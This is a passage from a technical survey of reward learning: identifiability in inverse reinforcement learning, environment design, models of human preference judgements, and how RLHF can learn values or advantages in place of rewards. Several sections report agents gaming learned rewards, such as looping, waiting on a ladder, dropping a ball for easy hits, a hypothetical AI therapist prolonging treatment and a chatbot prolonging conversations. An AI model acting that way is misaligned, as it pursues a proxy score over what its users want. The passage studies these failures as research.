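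Cao and colleagues warned that small errors in the estimated policies can have large effects if the equations are close to redundant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example with two states, where the true reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the other. In the first environment the actions have no effect, and in the second one action has a tiny effect in one state. This pair passes the rank test. But the negative of the true reward also fits both experts almost perfectly, because the experts have almost no influence on the state and so act almost at random. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the good state. An agent that always takes its best action will stay there under the true reward but leave at every opportunity under its negative.

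They replace the yes or no answer with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a flat subspace, like a plane, in the space of all reward tables. Two such subspaces always share the constant rewards. The second principal angle, θ, is the smallest angle between them once we set aside this shared direction. If θ is zero, the environments share another shaping term and the rank test fails. Otherwise, their theorem limits the loss from using the recovered reward in any environment:

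loss ≤ fitting error / (c × sin²(θ/2))

The fitting error is how far the observed experts fall short of optimal behaviour under the recovered reward, and c depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the limit four times as large.

They tested this on a windy grid, using demonstrations from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. When the wind was stronger, the two environments differed more, the recovered reward came closer to the true one, and agents trained on the recovered reward did better in a south wind and on a grid with rearranged controls.

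The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the actual loss. For the usual soft-optimal expert, the limit contains a factor of exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the weight on varied choices. In the key example, R = 10, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, so this factor is e²⁰⁰. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their constants tend to be large and that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

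They also prove that a reward recovered from a single expert in one environment works reasonably well in environments close enough to the original, as measured by the largest principal angle. So although observing the expert in a second, very similar environment helps little in working out the reward, a reward learned in one will usually work in the other.

All of this requires a soft-optimal expert, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult without one. With a perfect expert, for example, unlocking the door doesn't narrow the range of −9 to 1 for the bonus on steps that start in K, because the expert goes straight in for any bonus below 1. But adding the seven-step corridor would lower the upper limit to about 0.48.

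### Choosing the next environment

Moving a wall or changing an object's weight is often much easier than collecting another demonstration, so it makes sense to choose environments where we will learn the most from each demonstration.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) look for the environment where acting on their current beliefs about the reward is likely to lose the most. They start with a probability distribution over rewards. For each candidate environment, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss compared with an agent that knows the reward. They then ask the expert to act in the environment where this smallest loss is largest.

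One experiment tested this in a maze with three goals and some lava to avoid. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the observer learned nothing about the others. The method found all three goals in three rounds by moving obstacles between rounds. Adding obstacles at random did not reveal all three in the same number of rounds.

For larger problems they extended AIRL so that it learns one state-only reward for all environments but a separate potential for each:

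fᵢ(s, s′) = g(s) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

Each hᵢ can absorb the values specific to environment i, while g has to work in all of them. New agents were then trained on the recovered rewards in environments where the expert had never been observed. Their scores were scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's performance. In a continuous maze, rewards learned from deliberately chosen environments scored 71, compared with 53 for randomly chosen environments and 52 for a single environment. On two of the three simulated robots, random choice did slightly better than deliberate choice (56 against 52, and 40 against 35) and both did much better than a single environment, so most of the benefit there came from using several environments, not from how they were chosen.

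Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much information they would add, which they measure by the curvature of the expert's optimal soft value as the reward changes. High curvature in some direction means that changing the reward in that direction changes the expert's behaviour a lot, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that part of the reward. If the curvature is zero, the behaviour doesn't change, and that part of the reward can't be estimated from any number of demonstrations.

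Shaping gives zero curvature under their formula. The curvature in the direction of a reward change is proportional to the average squared advantage along the expert's paths, with advantages computed as if the change were the only reward. If the change is a shaping term, every action in a state has the same Q-value, −Φ(s), so every advantage is zero. In their fixed-length tasks, this also requires the final potential to be the same wherever the agent stops. Changes to the reward in unreachable states also give zero curvature.

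The directions with zero curvature change with the dynamics. The method adds up the curvature from all the demonstrations so far and looks for an environment with high curvature in the directions where the total is still low. In the key example, after watching the expert with the door locked and unlocked, it would find no curvature in the direction that adds reward for the key and adjusts the door-opening reward to match. The environment without the key has curvature in that direction, so it would be a good one to observe next.

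The curvature depends on the true reward, which the observer doesn't know at the start. The method therefore first uses each environment in turn until the estimated reward is good enough to guide the choice. It then always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain. Villin and colleagues show that this gain also limits how badly the current reward can do in an environment, so the method collects demonstrations where the guarantee is weakest.

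They prove that after n rounds the worst loss over the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithms. This is because the squared error in the estimated reward falls as 1/n, and the loss of a soft-optimal agent grows with the square of that error when the estimate is close to the right reward. The rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments, although having more of them can lengthen the warm-up. For any other environment, the bound has a second term that doesn't shrink. This term covers directions in the reward that can't be identified from any available environment, such as the reward for the key if the observer can unlock the door but can't remove the key.

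In one set of experiments, they used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method had 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments, except the last two in the table, which used only one of the 10. They then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In the first column, the 10 environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, and in the second, some were much more unusual than others.

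| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' approach | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments carefully made little difference when they were all about equally useful. It helped more with the uneven set, where cycling through them wasted demonstrations on environments that added little. The last two rows show a general risk of IRL. When the observer had only one environment, the recovered reward transferred worse than copying the expert's policy.

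The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 random mazes. Choosing by information gain without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60. The guarantee depends on the warm-up, so it doesn't cover the version that achieved the fivefold reduction. Villin and colleagues can't calculate how long the warm-up should be, and they set it to a third of the demonstrations, which they suggest was too cautious.

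Their method often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that no reachable square is better than another, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed these mazes as giving no information. The locked room without a key is the same kind of test, but we would learn nothing from it if we had already assumed a state-only reward, because both actions leave the agent in S.

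Both approaches require a lot of computation because the observer has to find an optimal policy for each environment it uses. The information method can reuse these policies to choose the next environment, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' method has to compute new ones for every candidate. Villin and colleagues have tested theirs only in small worlds with a finite number of states.

### What the expert has to know

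The observer assumes that the expert understands each new environment. Suppose we unlock the door but don't tell the expert, who still reaches for the key 76% of the time. If we assume the expert knows the door is unlocked, we have to explain why they go for the key first. A reward of 2.7 for picking up the key and 0.27 for trying the door in S, with the correct reward everywhere else, fits the behaviour in both environments exactly. The second environment, which was meant to rule out a reward for getting the key, instead provides false evidence for one.

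We should therefore tell the expert about the change or give them time to discover it, and discard the demonstrations from before the expert adapted. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person in an environment that changes over time, which is common in economics, but this too works only if the person adapts to the changes. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold if the expert is slightly worse than optimal, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

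The expert must also want the same things in every environment. Someone who buys an electric car may have started to care more about the climate, and a comparison between two drivers may reflect their tastes as much as their cars. The data can sometimes expose such differences. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, a value-distinguishing pair may have no single reward that fits both experts, in which case at least one of the assumptions is wrong. But finding a reward that fits both doesn't prove that the assumptions are right, since the expert who didn't know about the unlocked door also fits a single reward perfectly.

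## Human comparisons and ratings

People can often judge how well a task is done even if they can't demonstrate it. In the usual method of learning a reward from judgements, a person watches pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. An algorithm then fits a reward to these choices. Learning a reward this way is the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models.

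In the example of the key and the locked door, a person who wants the treasure will probably prefer a clip of the agent picking up the key to one of it trying the locked door. Neither clip contains any reward, so an algorithm that counts only the reward within a clip has to assign a reward to picking up the key to fit this preference, as with capturing the queen in chess.

### Three accounts of a judgement

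Researchers have proposed three scores that people might use to judge a clip. For a clip of n steps that ends in state sₙ, they are:

partial return = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

summed advantage = A*₀ + γA*₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹A*ₙ₋₁

bootstrapped return = partial return + γⁿV(sₙ)

The partial return counts only the reward within the clip. The summed advantage measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones, and some papers use its negative, called regret. The bootstrapped return, the score from the chess example, adds the person's estimate of future reward, V, to the partial return. In all three accounts, a person picks the higher-scoring of two clips with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between their scores.

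The table gives the scores for clips of a single step in the key example, assuming that the person's V is the true V*.

| Clip | Partial return | Summed advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to K (pick up key) | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| S to S (try locked door) | 0 | −0.81 | 7.29 |
| K to T (open door) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| K to K (wait with key) | 0 | −0.9 | 8.1 |
| T to End (treasure) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

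Someone who judges by partial return is indifferent between picking up the key and trying the locked door. If they judge by bootstrapped return or summed advantage instead, the scores differ by 0.81 and they prefer picking up the key 69% of the time. When the dynamics involve no chance, the summed advantage is the bootstrapped return minus V*(s₀), the value of the clip's first state, so the two can give different preferences only when the clips start in different states. For example, taking the treasure and picking up the key are equally good decisions, but taking the treasure has the higher bootstrapped return.

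Summed advantage also differs from partial return and bootstrapped return when chance affects the outcome. If an agent buys a lottery ticket and wins, the clip has high partial and bootstrapped returns, but its summed advantage is negative because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

### How people judge in practice

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example in which partial return seems clearly wrong as a model of preference. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but most people would surely prefer the second.

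In one experiment, people recruited online compared clips from a delivery game. The agent earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for running into a sheep, and loses a point or two for most steps on the way. The summed advantage predicted people's choices better than the partial return did. Rewards fitted on the assumption that people judge by advantage also led to policies that matched people's interests better.

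Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons from someone who judges by advantage determine which policies are optimal, whereas comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't. But knowing the optimal policies isn't enough to tell means from ends. Shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so a person who judges by advantage would make the same choices under the true reward and under the shaped reward of 4.5 for picking up the key. If the rater judges by partial return instead, comparisons of short fragments can expose a false reward for the key.

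Ratings of single actions have a similar problem. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train simulated dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each move, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that led along the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20, so a dog that maximised treats would do better to keep circling than to go into the house.

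Shaping can't produce these ratings because, without discounting, it adds up to zero around any loop. Exact advantages can't either, because they are never positive. About half of the participants praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, roughly as if they were adding a constant to the advantage. Another large group rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Treating the path as good in itself lets a dog earn rewards by walking back and forth.

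People might give less praise once a dog has learned the task. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days, and on the last day it walked around the loop. Rewards for correct moves declined over time, but 24 of them still gave a positive total. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to tell the learner which actions are correct, and expect the learner to understand them that way. A longer 2019 article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, compares the same two ways of using feedback and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

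### When the learned reward is an advantage

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied what happens if people judge by advantage but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. Both scores are sums of one number per step, so the algorithm can fit the choices perfectly, but the numbers it outputs as rewards are estimates of the optimal advantage, A*.

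Using the exact A* as the reward would do no harm in the original environment, and even estimates of it can help. In 100 small environments, agents learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward.

The highest value in each state should be 0, but errors in the estimates may put the fitted one above or below 0. If the two clips in every pair have the same length, the comparisons can't correct a constant shift, because adding a constant to the reward for each step doesn't change any choice. These errors matter when the agent can affect how long the task lasts.

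Suppose the task in the key example stops once the agent takes the treasure, with no further steps in End, and the learned reward is A* + c. From K, opening the door and taking the treasure then gives c + 0.9c = 1.9c, while waiting forever gives 10(c − 0.9). If c is above about 1.11, waiting gives more and the agent never opens the door.

Knox and colleagues predicted the direction of such errors from the total reward around loops, which are paths that end in the state where they began. Without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating a loop with a positive total, so it never ends the task. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever brings unlimited negative reward, so the agent ends the task even if it should have kept going.

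They tested this in 1,080 runs with simulated judges in 90 small grids, varying the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the judges made mistakes. In each run, they compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned value in each state, which is the right way to use an advantage. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

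So the mistake was usually harmless in these grids, but nobody has explained what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative. A partial remedy is to include steps after the end of the task in the clips and fix their reward at 0, as a reference point for the other steps. This brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. Knox and colleagues warn that even with this remedy, the learned function often gives agents an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the task.

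Their analysis may also help explain why RLHF has worked well for chatbots. Developers usually learn a score from comparisons of single responses, then train the chatbot to maximise the score of each response without considering later turns in the conversation. This would be short-sighted if the score were a reward, but if it is an advantage, the response with the highest score is also the best one for the whole conversation. The unknown constant would matter, however, if a developer added up these scores over a conversation. If the constant were positive, the chatbot could raise its total score by prolonging the conversation.

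### When the learned reward is a value

Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion by studying rewards that contain some of V* instead of A*. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant, it equals:

(1 − β) r + β V*

Here β is the degree of conflation, with 0 < β ≤ 1. They judge policies by their average reward per step over an endless run. V*(s) is therefore a relative value, the total extra reward an agent can expect from starting in s, compared with collecting the best average reward at every step.

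Their example has three states. The "common state" has a reward of 0, the "instrumental goal" has a reward of −1 and the "terminal goal" has a large reward, M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at the instrumental goal. It can stay there or move to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step, which is the highest average possible.

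Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives x instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. An agent that stays there collects x at every step. An agent that keeps moving collects x + 20 per cycle, and a cycle takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average. Staying is better if:

x > 20ε/(1 + ε)

For ε = 1/15 this threshold is 1.25. Above it, the agent stops at the instrumental goal and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get. The table also shows the results when the agent takes twice as long to leave the common state. The third row applies when the whole reward is conflated with V*, rather than changed only at the instrumental goal.

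| With M = 20 | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Best true reward per step | 1.12 | 0.59 |
| Learned reward at the instrumental goal above which the agent stays there | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Degree of conflation β above which the agent stays there | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| True reward per step if it stays | −1 | −1 |

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learned reward of M/20, which is 1 here, at the instrumental goal. This reward stops the agent only if ε is below 1/19, so it does at ε = 1/30 but not at ε = 1/15. They prove in their first theorem that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst possible outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. When M is very large, the agent can tolerate a degree of only about ε. The theorem covers only this three-state problem, and they leave a more general version to future work.

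Their second theorem shows how a standard algorithm could learn such a reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by bootstrapped return. The algorithm assumes that they judge by partial return, and it learns a state-only reward that also counts the clip's final state. Each comparison then depends only on the two states reached, s′ and s″. The person compares V*(s′) with V*(s″), and the algorithm models this as a comparison of r̂(s′) with r̂(s″). With unlimited data, r̂ must therefore equal V* plus a constant, provided that the comparisons link all the states.

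In the three-state problem with ε = 1/15, the learned rewards would be 0 for the common state, 16.8 for the instrumental goal and 18.9 for the terminal goal, apart from a constant. Staying at the instrumental goal gives 16.8 a step, while completing cycles gives 2.1. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this reward stays there for any M above about 1.08. They expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, but don't prove how harmful it would be.

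They suggest that conflation is dangerous when two conditions hold:

1. Some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Some states have high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The key example meets both, since the agent can take the treasure only once but can hold the key forever. If it could stay in the treasure room and collect 10 at every step, the values of S, K and T would be 81, 90 and 100. An agent trained on V* would then correctly go through the door and stay inside.

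Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts might give credit for each short period of resistance. The AI could then earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient, because a cured patient no longer needs therapy and provides no more reward. The company behind the AI would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step.

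### The ladder and the ball

The case of the agent stuck on a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and modeled choices between clips as depending on partial return. In one test, they froze the learned reward after a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent's learned reward kept rising while its actual score collapsed, and it did much worse than agents trained while the comparisons continued.

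Marklund and colleagues report that in Private Eye, the new agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Both conditions for harm hold in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely and finishing the level ends its chance of further reward.

However, it isn't clear that human judgements caused this. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher game score, and so the higher partial return. The frozen rewards probably came from these experiments, because Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human judges. Van Roy (2025) describes the comparisons behind the ladder case as human choices in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, but also attributes the experiment to an earlier paper.

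The learned reward for the ladder could have other causes. Ibarz and colleagues note that the learned rewards were less accurate over short intervals, and that agents could exploit imprecise timing in some games. Comparing whole clips doesn't show which moment earned the points, so some of the credit can go to the moments just before. In some runs, the algorithm also automatically preferred an expert's clips to the agent's, which would favour useful steps such as climbing the ladder even when they scored nothing.

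The experiments with human judges provide better evidence. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Hitting the ball is only a means of scoring, but the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball on purpose and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Although people were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, they also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour.

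Agents trained on human comparisons also did better than those trained on the program's in one game, Beamrider, probably because the extra rewards for progress helped them learn. Agents kept exploiting the learned reward only when Ibarz and colleagues froze it. If people keep comparing new clips during training, they see the agent standing on the ladder and can rate that behavior lower.

### Why the two results differ

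Knox and colleagues find the mistake mostly mild because A*, used as a reward, penalises wasted steps. Marklund and colleagues find it severe because V*, used the same way, can reward an agent for waiting.

When both clips in each pair start in the same state and the dynamics are deterministic, people who judge by advantage make the same choices as people who judge by bootstrapped return, because the two scores differ only by the value of that state. The choices in Marklund and colleagues' second theorem could therefore have come from people who judge by advantage. The learned reward is V* because the algorithm allows that reward to depend only on the state.

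The table shows what an algorithm that assumes partial return learns from unlimited comparisons of single steps, again without chance in the dynamics.

| People judge by | Starting states in each pair | Learned reward depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Any | State and action | A* plus a constant |
| Bootstrapped return | Any | State and action | Q* plus a constant |
| Either | Same | State and action | A* plus an unknown number for each state |
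| Either | Same | State only | V* plus a constant, if the comparisons link all the states |

In IRL with a soft-optimal expert, a state-only reward can prevent the key from getting a reward of its own, but with these comparisons it guarantees that the key gets one. A reward that depends on the state and action can represent the gain from picking up the key as part of the step from S to K, whereas a state-only reward has to attach the gain to K, where the agent can collect it repeatedly.

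The third row is also risky because people never compare steps from different states, so the unknown number for K could be large enough to make waiting there worthwhile. Comparing steps from different states would fix these numbers relative to one another. But if people judge by bootstrapped return, the result is Q*, which also keeps the agent outside the door.

If people judge clips by bootstrapped return, longer clips should reduce the problem. The value of the last state counts only once, however many rewards come before it, and a clip that runs to the end of the task has no later reward to estimate.

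### Learning the reward and the value separately

To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward r and the value function V separately, as in the chess example. The agent then trains on r alone, so in the key example the appeal of having the key can stay in V.

Their main theorem assumes that some reward function represents what the person wants over the long run, and that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue and choosing the clip with the better overall future. The imagined future may be completely wrong, but its long-run course must not depend on how the clip ended. Under these assumptions, some pair of r and V fits the person's choices between clips of every length, and in every pair that fits, r represents what the person wants.

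Wrong beliefs do no harm because they affect r only through the average reward that the person expects per step, which is a constant. Their other effects go into V.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The two people often chose differently, but the method recovered the same reward from both. When each clip had three states and the two clips in each pair ended in different states, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the true rewards were 0 and 1.

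Learning became much slower when the simulated people gave more weight to the future. One remedy is to compare only clips that end in the same state. The value of that state then cancels, so an algorithm that assumes partial return can also use the comparison correctly. In the key example, we could compare a clip of the agent picking up the key with a clip of it waiting with the key. Both end in K, so a person who judges by bootstrapped return and wants only the treasure has no preference. Someone for whom picking up the key really was worth 4.5 and waiting −0.5 would choose the first clip 99% of the time.

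The comparisons must also include pairs of clips that start in different states. Suppose we add a shaping term with potential Φ to the reward and subtract Φ from V. The bootstrapped return of every clip then falls by Φ(s₀), which cancels if both clips start in the same state. With potentials of 0, 5, 5 and 0, comparisons between clips that start in the same state therefore can't rule out the reward of 4.5 for picking up the key. Comparing the key being picked up with the door being opened can, because a person prefers opening the door 71% of the time under the true reward, while the false reward and V predict 2%.

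This is a serious limitation for language models because people normally compare responses to the same prompt. One-step clips aren't enough either, even if they start in different states, because any part of the next state's value can move between V and the step's reward without changing any score.

The method is also robust to some errors in its assumptions about how people judge. By setting V to 0 everywhere, it can recover the right reward if people judge by partial return, or return A* as the reward if they judge by advantage. Marklund and Van Roy count returning A* as a success when the person's beliefs about the environment are correct, because A* leads to the right policies in that environment. But a stored A* can fail once the environment changes, as with the unlocked door.

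If people judge by advantage and have wrong beliefs, the method fails even in the original environment. Someone who thinks the robot can pass through the left-hand wall will approve of it walking into that wall. The algorithm then learns a reward for doing so, and the robot keeps bumping into the wall.

Comparing clips with the same ending doesn't help with people who judge by advantage, either. They would choose picking up the key over waiting with it 71% of the time, because waiting wastes a step. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return would infer from this that picking up the key has a reward 0.9 higher than waiting.

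Marklund and Van Roy suggest a more general model that adds a separate term for the clip's first state, so that it covers both kinds of judge when the dynamics are deterministic. But this term can absorb the Φ(s₀) that would otherwise reveal shaping, so the model would fit the choices equally well with any potential, and we again couldn't tell whether the person likes having the key. To avoid this ambiguity, we need to know how the person judges. So far, the method has been tested only on simulated people who judged exactly as it assumes.
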